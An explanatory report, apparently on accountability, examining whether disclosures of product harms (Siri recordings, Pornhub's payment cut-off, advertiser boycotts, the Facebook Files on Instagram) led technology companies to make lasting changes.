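# Which harm disclosures changed what technology companies do, and which did not

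## What counts as a disclosure, and what counts as a change

A harm disclosure is information about harm from a company's product that reaches people outside the group that already knew it. Technology companies are often the first to learn that their products do harm, because they hold the usage logs, complaints and internal research, most of which they never release. Since the mid-2010s, insiders, academics, litigants and public bodies have made many such disclosures about social media, voice assistants, face recognition and, more recently, AI chatbots. Companies changed the product within days of some disclosures and only years after others. Some disclosures led only to an apology, or to cuts in the research that had produced the findings. This matters for AI policy because incident reporting, published safety research and whistleblower channels all rely on somebody acting on the information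 once it is out.

Comparing the cases takes some fixed terms, since "the company responded" can describe anything from a press release to a redesign.

### Six routes out of a company

In a leak, someone passes internal documents out of a company without its permission. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, a regulator, a legislature or the press. Leaks and testimony often arrive together but provide different evidence. Leaked documents can show what a company knew and when, while a whistleblower can explain what nobody wrote down, though that testimony depends on one person's memory and credibility.

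An external audit is a systematic test of a product by people who do not work for the company that makes it. Gender Shades, for example, audited commercial face-analysis software. Auditors can observe how a product behaves without an insider's help, but they usually cannot find out what its makers knew about it.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. It can produce far more documents than a leaker could take, but courts often put them under a protective order, which may stop the information from reaching anyone beyond the opposing lawyers. A regulatory finding is a public body's formal conclusion, preliminary or final, that a company broke a rule or created a risk. An incident report is a company's notice to an authority, usually required by law, that its system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

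A single case can involve several kinds of disclosure. The Facebook case of 2021, for example, began with leaked documents and continued with testimony to legislators. If a company changes its product after a leak, a hearing and a lawsuit, it is not obvious which of them caused the change.

### Four levels of response

What a company does afterwards falls into four levels:

1. A statement. The company apologises, denies, explains or promises, and nothing else need change.
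2. A written policy change. The company alters its published rules or terms, whether or not the product changes.
3. A product change. The company alters a feature, a default setting, a model or a data practice that users meet.
4. A measured outcome. The harm itself, or a close proxy for it, changes between a measurement before and a measurement after.

Companies can skip these levels, and reaching a lower one does not mean they will reach a higher one. A new privacy control is a product change even if hardly anyone finds it, in which case the harm may continue much as before. Measured outcomes are rare because someone must have measured the harm before the disclosure, and often only the company has the data to do so.

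At every level, it also matters how long the change took, counting from the day the public learned of the harm, and whether it lasted. A suspension can be quick because it requires only a decision, while a new default setting requires engineering work and a software release. Companies announce changes but seldom announce reversals, so finding out whether a change lasted means checking the product years later, which few people do.

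### Did the disclosure cause the change?

A company that makes a change after a disclosure may have been planning it already. The change may also result more from a new law, a competitor's move or a fall in the cost of making it. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these possibilities, but none is conclusive alone.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If a company drops a long-standing practice a week after a newspaper describes it, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Timing is weaker evidence when the gap is longer, because there are more other possible causes. A very short gap can also mislead, since a complicated new feature that appears within days of a disclosure was probably already in development.

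The company's own documents are more direct evidence of why it made a decision. The best are internal messages whose writers did not expect outsiders to read them. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company has reasons to present a forced change as a response to its customers or an expression of its values, and its lawyers have reasons to deny that the change is an admission of anything.

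Comparing the company named in a disclosure with competitors that were not named can reveal a common cause. If competitors with the same practice made the same change at the same time, something other than the disclosure probably caused it. But competitors may also change because they fear being exposed next, and then the comparison hides the disclosure's effect on them.

Last, an order may require the change. In the United States this is often a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. An order is about the strongest evidence of causation available for the terms it contains. But it covers only those terms, some of which may describe what the company already does, and it leaves open whether the disclosure caused the order.

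The enforcing party is whoever can impose consequences on the company after a disclosure: a court, a regulator, an advertiser, a payment company, customers or employees. Information alone does not compel a company to act, so it is useful to ask, for each case below, who could have imposed serious consequences on the company for doing nothing, and whether they were likely to.

### A worked example: the Siri recordings

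In July 2019 The Guardian reported that Apple was passing a small proportion of recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, to contractors around the world for "grading". The graders judged whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether Siri could have been expected to help, and whether its answer was appropriate. One contractor, who asked for anonymity, described hearing doctors with their patients, what sounded like drug deals, and sex. The most sensitive material came from accidental activations. Siri is meant to activate when a user says "hey Siri", but the sound of a zip could also trigger it, and an Apple Watch might then record for 30 seconds. The contractor said graders could report an accidental activation as a technical problem but had no procedure for sensitive content. Apple's privacy documents for consumers did not explicitly mention human listeners.

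Under the definitions above, this was whistleblower testimony through the press, not a leak, because the article relied on the contractor's account and quoted no internal documents.

Apple first responded with a statement, telling The Guardian that grading covered less than 1% of daily activations and that the requests were not associated with users' Apple IDs. A week later, the company said, "While we conduct a thorough review, we are suspending Siri grading globally," as Axios' *Apple suspends program in which humans review users' Siri queries* (2019) reported on 2 August. It also promised users a choice about taking part once grading resumed. The suspension counts as a product change because it changed what happened to people's recordings, although nobody would have noticed it on their phone and Apple could have reversed it without users noticing.

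On 28 August 2019, Apple apologised and set out three new rules in a written policy, *Improving Siri's privacy protections*. It would no longer keep audio by default. Users could opt in to sharing audio samples, and opt out again at any time. Only Apple employees, no longer contractors, would listen to the samples. PYMNTS's *Apple Suspends Program That Eavesdropped On Siri Conversations* relayed a report that Apple had laid off more than 300 contractors who had been doing this work.

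The new controls had reached a test version of the iPhone software by 10 October, according to MacRumors' *Apple Adds Option to Delete Siri History and Opt Out of Sharing* (2019). Users could delete their recordings from Apple's servers, except those Apple had already sampled for review, which it no longer linked to a device. The Verge's *How to delete your Siri history in iOS 13.2* (2019) covered the general release on 28 October. The suspension came 7 days after The Guardian's report of 26 July, the written policy after 33 days and the new settings after 94.

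There is no measured outcome. One possible measure is the number of accidental recordings that strangers heard per month before and after the changes. Apple said in its August statement that the graded sample was less than 0.2% of requests, but it gave no total and did not say how many were accidental. The changes also dealt only with what happens after Siri wakes by mistake, not with how often it does.

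#### Whether it lasted

For audio it has, with one known lapse. A bug in iOS 15 turned on the sharing setting for what Apple called a small portion of devices, and Apple received recordings from some people who had opted out, according to MacRumors' *iOS 15.4 Beta 2 Fixes Bug That Caused Some iPhones to Record* (2022). Apple turned the setting off for many users in version 15.2, but they learned why only in February 2022, when a test version of 15.4 began asking for permission again, according to Malwarebytes' *Apple accidentally kept some Siri recordings from iPhones, even for opted-out users* (2022).

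Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, still included both the opt-in and the employees-only rule. But Apple had said in 2019 that it would keep using transcripts, and under its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, it stores transcripts of Siri interactions for up to two years without an opt-in and may review a subset of them. A person may therefore still read what someone said to Siri by accident, but not hear it without an opt-in.

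All of this is the company's own description of its practice, and the iOS 15 bug shows that practice can differ from policy. Thomas Le Bonniec, who had worked for an Apple subcontractor in Cork, Ireland, sent European data protection authorities an open letter, *On the matter of Apple's massive collection of recordings and data* (2020). He wrote that nobody had verified that Apple had stopped, and that sources had told him it had not. He also described work that The Guardian's report had not covered, in which staff tagged words in the recordings to link them to users' contacts, locations or music. By signing the letter, he put his name to a disclosure that had been anonymous and breached his non-disclosure agreement.

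The OECD's AI incident monitor also lists the case, under the heading *Apple's Siri AI Accused of Mass Privacy Violations by Whistleblower* (2020). The entry draws on press coverage. Apple did not file it, so it is not an incident report in the sense used here.

#### Whether the report caused it

The timing is strong evidence that the reports led to at least the suspension. In its August statement, Apple also attributed the suspension to customers' concern over "recent reports", and the new rules to the review that followed. Public statements have the weakness noted above, but Apple could easily have left the reports out.

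*Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants* (Harding, 2019) reports that Google suspended human review at about the same time as Apple. Google can't show what a company would have done without being exposed, because its own listening programme had come to light earlier that July, and Amazon's had in April. Apple may have been reacting partly to Google, or both may have feared regulators. A better comparison is between Apple before and after its own exposure. Le Bonniec's job in Cork ran from 13 May to 16 July, so Apple's subcontractors were still listening to Siri recordings well after the Amazon story broke. Apple kept the programme going after its rivals were exposed and suspended it only after a week of exposure itself.

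No order required the opt-in. Users filed a class action on 7 August 2019, five days after news of the suspension, and it ended in the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), effective 31 December 2024. Apple agreed to pay $95 million and admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to publish a web page explaining the opt-in. Judge Jeffrey White gave final approval on 22 September 2025 in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), directing the parties to perform the agreement and keeping jurisdiction to enforce it. The order is good evidence of what caused the web page, but weaker evidence of what caused the deletion, which Apple might have carried out already. It cannot explain the opt-in, which was almost six years old by then. When Apple settled, it likewise told Silicon Republic that it had "already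 addressed" the grading concerns in 2019 (*Siri 'never used' for advertising, Apple claims*).

The lawsuit added little to public knowledge either. The parties had been through "extensive discovery", but the settlement left in force a protective order governing the return or destruction of the material they had exchanged.

#### Who could impose a cost

Apple's settlement of the lawsuit accusing Siri of eavesdropping came late and cost the company little. The $95 million was roughly half a day's profit at Apple's average rate since September 2014, based on the $705 billion total reported in KQED's *Apple to Pay $95 Million to Settle Lawsuit Accusing Siri of Eavesdropping*. Claimants received about $8 a device, according to *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement* (Levine, 2026).

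Regulators were slower still. Le Bonniec wrote in May 2020 that he knew of no investigation of Apple. In October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office said it had referred the Siri recordings to France's cybercrime office (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri*, 2025). According to the blog post *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*, the referral followed a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, based on Le Bonniec's testimony. Apple's response stayed at the first level. A spokesperson pointed reporters to its January 2025 statement, *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri*, and declined to say more.

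That leaves the customers, the only enforcing party Apple mentioned in August 2019. They had more leverage over Apple than over most companies, because Apple sold its products partly on privacy. In January 2019 it had bought a billboard at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas promising that "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone", which a contractor contradicted in a newspaper six months later.

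## Press exposure, and what happens when advertisers or payment companies react

Apple stopped grading Siri recordings a week after The Guardian described the practice, but a single case can't show whether press coverage usually has that effect. Companies often change nothing after bad publicity, and people rarely write case studies of articles that had no effect. A fair test needs to include all the coverage and all the changes companies made over a long period, including the months when nothing happened.

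### A count of bad coverage and new rules

*How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, by Nahema Marchal, Katzenbach and five others, reports a test of this kind. Katzenbach (2024), in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting*, said he believed it was the first to measure the question at scale.

The team collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 US and UK outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. They discarded articles that mentioned a platform only in passing and kept those with one of the three names in the headline, which left 19,560. To count rule changes, they used an archive of the platforms' public rules, built from saved copies of web pages. Leaving out cosmetic edits, they counted 252 changes between 2007 and 2021: 126 by Facebook, 90 by Twitter and 36 by YouTube. YouTube's total may be low partly because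 the team tracked only its terms of service and privacy policy, not its community guidelines.

The team used a sentiment classifier to identify negative articles. One member, Felix Hamborg, had helped develop it using more than 11,000 hand-labelled news items, and the team trained it further on 1,035 sentences from their own collection. It then labelled 80% of cases correctly. Its F1 score for negative articles, which combines the share of its negative labels that were correct with the share of negative articles it found, rose from 0.54 to 0.72 with the extra training. Random mistakes would tend to hide a relationship rather than create one, but mistakes concentrated on one platform could distort the result in either direction. The classifier labelled 34% of the articles negative. Most of those were about Facebook, and their number rose noticeably after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures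 of 2018.

The team connected the two records using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as a relapse. Because a platform can change its rules many times, they chose a version for recurrent events that restarts the clock after every change. They tested whether a new change becomes more likely as negative articles accumulate, with a one-week delay to give the company time to react. They also controlled for total coverage, non-negative coverage, articles about regulatory action, and competitors' rule changes.

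The main result was a hazard ratio of 1.06. The hazard is roughly the chance that a platform changes its rules in a given week, if it hasn't already done so since the previous change. With all else equal, each extra unit of negative coverage raises that chance by 6%, for example from 10% to 10.6%. The increases multiply, so ten extra units would raise it by about 79%. The team put the probability of so strong a result arising by chance at under one in a thousand.

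The other ratios were all below 1: 0.98 for total coverage, 0.97 for non-negative coverage, 0.87 for coverage of regulatory action and 0.68 for a competitor's recent change. The last is surprising, since one might expect platforms to copy each other. It is some evidence that industry-wide trends do not explain the main result.

The data did not support two of the team's three hypotheses. The team expected a company's profits to strengthen or weaken the effect, but found no significant evidence that they did. They also expected criticism of a platform's policies and strategy to have more effect than other criticism, but its hazard ratio was 1.05, no higher than for negative coverage in general. The second result makes it harder to interpret the main finding as companies fixing the specific problems journalists exposed.

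The 6% is also an average of an effect that changed over time. The effect was strongest in the first three months after the previous rule change and turned negative after about 32 weeks, though the later estimates are less certain. The team acknowledged that this violates the model's assumption that the ratio stays constant over time.

A larger limitation is that all 252 events are written policy changes, the second of the four levels of response, and the team did not look at what the changes said. A new rule against harassment counts the same as a reworded clause on data sharing, and a rule that made the harm worse would count the same too. *Scandalous Design* (Bossetta, 2020) introduced a term for changes in how platforms operate that follow a scandal, but a count of policy documents would miss any such change that did not alter the written rules.

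The study was also observational, so it could not establish that coverage caused the changes, as the researchers made clear. An election scandal, for example, can produce both bad headlines and new rules without the headlines causing the rules. Controlling for total coverage deals with part of this problem, because big events attract coverage of every kind, and the researchers found no sign that rule changes set off negative coverage in the following four weeks. It's reasonable to conclude that platforms change their rules more often under sustained criticism, but this doesn't show whether users are better off.

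### Shocks and exceptions

In *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie use the term "public shock" for an incident that draws widely visible criticism of a platform, calls its basic workings into question and pressures its owners to behave differently. They argue that companies often respond by making an exception in specific circumstances while keeping their usual practice.

Their main example is Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares automatically when demand is high. Fares rose in New York after Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, and users accused Uber of profiting from the storm. On 1 November Uber stopped the surge, promised drivers double their normal fee and gave up its commission. The offer ended a day later, having reportedly cost Uber $100,000. New York's attorney general investigated, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its prices in emergencies. It extended the cap to the whole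 United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and fares for people leaving the area rose to as much as four times the usual level. Uber again backed down, offered refunds and later apologised.

The first disclosure produced a product change within days and, with a state official involved, a lasting rule within two years. Neither protected people in Sydney. Ananny and Gillespie think public outcry is a poor way to govern platforms because each outcry concerns one incident at one company and fades quickly, and because the company usually writes the terms of the exception. They also guess that Uber chose a cap that would rarely apply.

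If advertisers or payment companies react to a disclosure, the pressure on the platform may outlast the news coverage, because a loss of income lasts longer than outrage.

### Pornhub and the card companies

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, the best-known site of MindGeek (now Aylo). The campaigner Laila Mickelwait had already been making this accusation for years, according to Christianity Today. Another campaign group had met Visa and Mastercard earlier in 2020 to ask them to stop processing Pornhub's payments, according to the Associated Press' *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020).

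Pornhub and the card companies acted within ten days of the column. Mastercard was investigating by 6 December, according to Marcus's *Mastercard to investigate claims of child abuse on Pornhub* (2020). On 8 December Pornhub banned uploads by unverified users. It also banned downloads and promised more moderation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020). On 10 December Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site, saying its investigation had confirmed violations of its standards, and Visa suspended the use of its cards while its investigation was still under way. On 14 December Pornhub took down the videos that unverified users had already uploaded.

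Madio, a platform economist, and three colleagues recovered the number of videos on Pornhub and its two largest rivals from archived copies of the sites. Madio and colleagues presented these counts in January 2025:

| Date | Pornhub | XNXX | XVideos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2020 | 13,770,758 | 8,806,304 | 9,751,026 |
| 16 December 2020 | 2,901,218 | 8,829,659 | 9,743,823 |
| 20 June 2021 | 3,284,569 | 8,666,671 | 9,753,277 |

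The rivals also hosted users' videos and removed almost nothing, so an industry-wide trend can't explain what Pornhub did. The comparison is less useful for separating the column's effect from that of the card companies, since both singled out Pornhub. The order of events helps a little. Pornhub banned unverified uploads while Mastercard was investigating but before the card companies cut it off, and it removed the existing unverified videos only after the cut-off. Years of similar accusations had led to neither change. Most likely, the column prompted the card companies to act and their pressure led Pornhub to change, though the column may also have contributed directly to the upload ban.

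Later allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, support the second half of that account. The FTC and the state of Utah alleged in 2025 that the company decided to audit its sites for abuse material only in 2020, when card processors threatened to fine it or cut it off and the media began reporting on the issue. According to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), the complaint alleged that the company suspended offending channels to avoid the card companies' fines and restored most of them "once the threat had passed". It banned five of the 35 channels that one audit identified. The company settled the case, so these allegations were not tested at trial. If they are true, the card companies' threats alone had produced only temporary changes.

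#### Where the viewers went

The June 2021 count shows that the mass removal lasted, but its effect on the harm is less clear. In *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared daily visits to adult sites with visits to other kinds of site, before and after the cut-off. They estimated that traffic to the dominant platform fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits to small, loosely regulated "fringe" sites rose by 55%, while visits to mainstream rivals rose by 10%, as people used search engines and link aggregators to look for alternatives.

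Those percentages make the move to fringe sites look bigger than it was, because those sites started with little traffic. In the January slides, Madio and colleagues estimate that fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million visits a day and mainstream rivals gained 27 to 43 million, while MindGeek's sites lost 25 to 28 million. Most of the displaced viewing seems to have gone to large sites that had not removed their unverified videos.

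This is close to a measured outcome, but visits are a poor proxy for abuse. Many of the missing viewers probably wanted pirated or simply amateur pornography, and the traffic figures can't show how often anyone watched a video of a crime before or after the removal. Displacement can also happen without pressure from payment companies. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a study of sexual images made without the subject's consent, found that activity moved to other sites after the largest specialist site closed and did not slow overall.

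### YouTube, Facebook and the advertisers

Unlike card companies, advertisers are numerous, and each usually provides a small part of a platform's income, but they can still get quick results. In early March 2017, after brands found their advertisements running beside violent or otherwise objectionable videos, Procter & Gamble announced a boycott of social media. Dozens of companies boycotted YouTube and other platforms that spring. By 31 March, Google had made its default advertising settings more conservative and added three categories of content that advertisers could avoid, according to *Empire and the megamachine* (Hill, 2019).

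Hill compared this with the US Senate's inquiry into Russian influence on the 2016 election. Senators questioned the social media companies more than a year after the first reports, and for much of that time the companies denied there was much of a problem. When the companies appeared, they offered senators measures similar to those they had already given advertisers, such as more human reviewers and more automated removal. The similarity suggests that advertisers had determined what the companies would offer, though Hill cautions that two cases cannot establish a cause.

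In February 2019 advertisers left YouTube again, this time over predatory comments under videos of children, and YouTube disabled comments on many such videos. Users could see this product change, whereas the 2017 changes had mostly concerned advertisers' own settings and which videos could earn money.

In July 2020, companies boycotted Facebook over its handling of hate speech. Far more took part than had left YouTube in 2017, but Facebook changed much less than YouTube had.

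### Is it a matter of how few the payers are?

One explanation for the difference is that Pornhub depended on fewer companies for its income than Facebook did. Two companies could block most card payments to Pornhub, while Facebook sold advertising to millions of businesses and could lose many well-known ones without losing much income. On this view, a disclosure works fastest when a few businesses can cut off much of a company's income and one of them decides to act.

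The explanation fits those two cases but doesn't fit the others well. YouTube's advertisers were not especially concentrated in 2017, and Google still gave way within the month. Facebook itself has yielded to a handful of advertisers. Hill recounts that in 2013 campaigners wrote to companies whose ads appeared next to images of violence against women. Within weeks of the campaign going public, by Hill's account, Facebook acted on content it had previously refused to moderate. MindGeek depended on the same two card networks throughout 2020 but didn't clear its library until December.

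Even at Pornhub, the card ban did not by itself stop all revenue. Ferguson notes that MindGeek's free sites also earned money from advertising.

The payers' demands seem to matter at least as much. In 2017 advertisers asked mainly for control over where their advertisements ran. Google could provide this with new settings, which also made its product more attractive to them. Disabling comments in 2019 reduced activity on YouTube somewhat but left the videos in place. The companies boycotting Facebook in 2020 made a much larger request, that it change how it treated a broad and disputed category of speech across the whole service. Pornhub is the exception, since it made a very expensive change, and concentration probably explains why. A rough rule that covers all five episodes is that a company moves quickly when the income it could lose clearly exceeds the cost of what the payers want. Concentration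 raises the income at risk without affecting that cost. With so few cases, chosen because people remember them, this is a hypothesis at best.

Payment companies also decide whether to restore service to a site they have cut off. Pornhub had removed four-fifths of its videos, but Visa and Mastercard's bans were still in effect when The Independent published its retrospective, *An activist tried to take down trafficking on Pornhub*.

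### When payers force too much removal

Payment companies are not accountable to voters and do not have to explain their standards to the people whose work is removed. Critics object that these companies have so much leverage over platforms, and so little interest in the details, that they push platforms into removing lawful as well as unlawful material.

Pornhub's removal of videos gives this some support. The company chose which videos to remove by who had uploaded them, not by what they showed. Before then, anyone could post to the site, and BuzzFeed News noted that the uploads included gaming videos and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton*. Some performers complained that the company had also removed videos that complied fully with its rules. Thompson reports in *What content did Pornhub remove?* that one performer described having videos restored on request, after which the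 site flagged and disabled them again.

Almost two years after the removal, Thompson also checked a sample of 218,000 videos from 2008 to 2018 and found that about 56% had gone. Only 3,799 of the roughly 122,000 missing videos, about 3%, carried a notice that they had broken the site's terms. This is limited evidence that the removal was too broad, because Thompson assumed that moderators had applied the notices carelessly, and some uploaders had no doubt deleted their own videos over the years. The sample doesn't show how many of the missing videos were lawful.

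The FTC's complaint gives a better indication. It alleged that Pornhub had a backlog of more than 700,000 videos that users had flagged and nobody had reviewed, and that 30% of the 70,000 the company eventually checked were child sexual abuse material. At the time of the removal, Pornhub had acknowledged 118 incidents. The abuse was therefore probably far more common than the company admitted, which partly justifies drastic action. But the whole backlog was equal to only about 5% of the library, and Pornhub removed nearly 80%. Many illegal videos may never have been flagged, though, and the company had no quick way of finding them.

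The removal was also too narrow. It left up videos from the site's commercial "content partners", a group that had included Girls Do Porn. Pornhub kept that producer on while 22 women were suing the producer for fraud, and it later faced sex trafficking charges. The FTC alleged in its complaint that thousands of abusive videos remained on the company's sites after the removal. Meanwhile, verified performers, whose videos stayed up, lost their income from card payments, and some told BuzzFeed News that this had halved their earnings.

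Similar side effects followed the 2017 boycott. Hill found that YouTube creators who made educational or LGBTQ videos lost advertising revenue because their work was more likely to fall under labels such as "sensational and shocking" or "sexually suggestive". This could happen without any advertiser objecting to those videos specifically. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) uses an economic model to show that a platform funded by advertising can remove less or more content than is best for society, depending on what its advertisers and users want.

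Card companies have a further reason to drop a risky site altogether. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub (McGrady, 2026, *Court*). A payment company that stays with a risky site may therefore face a lawsuit, while one that leaves loses only a single customer's fees and bears none of the performers' losses.

Regulators have also sought broad removal, so private pressure alone is not to blame for it. The order that the FTC and Utah proposed in September 2025 requires the company to take down older videos until it has verified that everyone in them was an adult and consented. That goes further than Pornhub did in 2020, when it checked the uploader but not necessarily the other people on screen. The order came almost five years later, but it is public, a court can enforce it, and it sets out what a performer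 has to prove to get a video back.

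## Leaked research and insider testimony

Anyone could see the videos on Pornhub or the advertisements on YouTube. Other harms are hard to see from outside, such as an app's gradual effect on teenagers' mood or the number of employees who can open users' private data. Often the only good evidence is inside the company, so outsiders depend on an insider to describe or leak it.

The best-known insider is Frances Haugen, who joined Facebook (now Meta) to work on political misinformation. She described her actions in a public conversation that Hendrix transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (2022). She turned to Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, when Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team. Before leaving in May 2021, she gathered thousands of internal documents, many on subjects outside her job, because she wanted the record to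 stand on its own. The Journal began publishing its stories that September.

### What the Instagram studies asked

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), published on 14 September 2021, reported that the company's own researchers had repeatedly found Instagram harmful to a sizeable minority of teenage users, especially girls. The research appeared in five presentations over 18 months and drew on focus groups, diary studies and surveys. Many of the best-known figures come from two slide decks from autumn 2019, which Facebook published on 29 September with critical notes beside nearly every slide.

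For the October deck, researchers held focus groups with 40 American and British teenagers recruited because they were struggling with body image, low mood or similar problems. They also surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, asking which of 12 feelings they had had in the past month and whether any had started on Instagram. The feelings included loneliness, feeling unattractive and wanting to kill oneself. One slide put the share who traced suicidal thoughts to the app at 6% in the US and 13% in the UK. In its notes, Facebook pointed out that this calculation left out teenagers who had had problems but said none had started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Sixteen respondents, or 0.6% of everyone surveyed, had said their suicidal thoughts started on Instagram.

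The November deck, Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, covers a larger survey of users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, picked at random, about "hard life moments" in the previous 30 days. These questions did not mention Instagram. Anyone who said yes at least once then answered further questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no effect. Nearly 4,000 teenagers took part, but this filtering left fewer than 150 girls across all six countries to answer the question on body image. About a third of them said Instagram made it worse, and the researchers titled the slide "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The girls were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

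### Facebook's reply

Facebook's head of research replied on 26 September. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, argued that the Journal had misrepresented the studies. The "one in three" were girls who already had body image problems, not all girls. On the other 11 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are the answers for five of the 12:

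| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Facebook was right that these studies can't show cause and effect, since they only asked people what they thought Instagram had done to them. Michigan Public (2021) quoted the researcher Candice Odgers, who said large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use had mostly found no link with well-being. Facebook's complaint about "one in three" is weaker, because Wells and colleagues had written that the slide summarised research on girls who experience the issues, although much of the later coverage dropped that qualification.

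If self-reports can't establish that Instagram harms teenagers, as Facebook argued, they can't establish that it helps them either. A product can also help most of its users while seriously harming some. Facebook released only the two decks from 2019, not the 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people that Wells and colleagues had also described. The company had paired those surveys with its own data on how long the people used Instagram and what they saw there.

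The documents were much better evidence of what Facebook knew than of what Instagram did to teenagers. In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked for the internal research and received a six-page letter that did not include it. The documents also covered Project Daisy, a test of hiding the number of likes on a post. Researchers saw no improvement in overall well-being, but senior executives still argued for a launch on the grounds that press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Facebook gave users the option to hide like counts in May 2021.

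### The first year

Thirteen days after the Journal's article, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Mosseri (2021), in *Pausing 'Instagram Kids' and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, denied that this was an admission that the project was a bad idea. Campaigners and politicians had objected since reports of the plan leaked in March, according to EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of "Instagram Kids"* (2021), and state attorneys general had joined them. But Mosseri had told the Journal for its September article that the plan was still in the works, so the disclosures probably explain the timing of the pause. Facebook also gave up little by pausing, since the product had no users yet.

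Instagram made its next changes on 7 December, one day before Mosseri was due to testify to the Senate, as Thorbecke noted in *Instagram rolls out features to protect young users amid mounting controversies* (2021). It launched "Take a Break" in six countries. The feature suggests that users stop after scrolling for a while, and offers to set reminders. In the announcement, *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021), Mosseri also promised tools that would let parents see and limit their teenagers' time on the app, which arrived in March 2022.

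Neither the break prompt nor the parental tools began with the leak. Facebook's researchers had told the Journal before publication that they were testing a prompt to take a break, and the parental tools grew out of the work on Instagram Kids. Earlier in 2021, Instagram had also made young teenagers' accounts private by default and stopped adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them. The disclosures may still have sped up the December features.

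Both features were also optional. Mosseri reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set break reminders kept them on, but that figure excludes teenagers who never set one. Parent and teenager both had to consent to supervision, and fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram were using it by early 2024, according to internal research described by Michigan Public (2024). Meta has since said that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, as Mathur reported in *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens' Instagram algorithms* (2026), though that number does not measure how teenagers are doing.

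#### Feed ranking stayed

Haugen's main request was for the law to push platforms away from ranking posts by how much reaction they were likely to get, according to Social Media Today's *So what have we learned from the latest disclosure*.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that from 2018 Facebook organised its News Feed to produce "meaningful social interactions". An internal system gave a like one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, then multiplied these values according to how closely the people were connected. Posts that make people angry easily attract comments and reshares, and Facebook's data scientists warned that publishers and political parties were adapting to this. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

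Facebook staff proposed removing an extra boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. The company did so for civic and health content in spring 2020, and tests suggested that this reduced false content. But according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not extend the change if that meant materially fewer interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This was a month before the Journal's series, when the company already faced criticism over the January attack on the US Capitol.

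After the leak, engagement remained central to the ranking. In March 2022 Instagram added two chronological feeds, an idea Mosseri had supported at the December hearing. CBS News' *Instagram debuts new features that allow users to view posts* reported that the ranked feed stayed the default because, according to the company, its research showed people had a better experience with it. In August 2022 Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Civic Integrity, noted that Meta's plans for the US midterm elections did not mention temporary ranking changes. He called this "a big step backwards from 2020", in a comment collected in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*.

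Meta could change its feeds quickly when it wanted to. In July 2022, after users led by Kylie Jenner complained about too many recommended videos, Mosseri announced that Instagram would phase out several recent changes (Hearing, *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos*, 2022). These users could close the app, and Meta did not have to give up engagement to satisfy them.

#### Who could impose a cost

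Many people were angry with Meta by the end of 2021, but few could make it do anything soon. Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback* lists four congressional hearings and an investigation by state attorneys general. The share price had fallen about 9%. A November call left large investors dissatisfied, but Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes. The share of employees who felt optimistic fell by ten percentage points, and within two months employees' top questions to management were about pay. Advertisers did not repeat their 2020 boycott. Meta declined to apologise, told lawmakers on the right that Haugen was trying to help the Democrats, and restricted employees' access to sensitive research.

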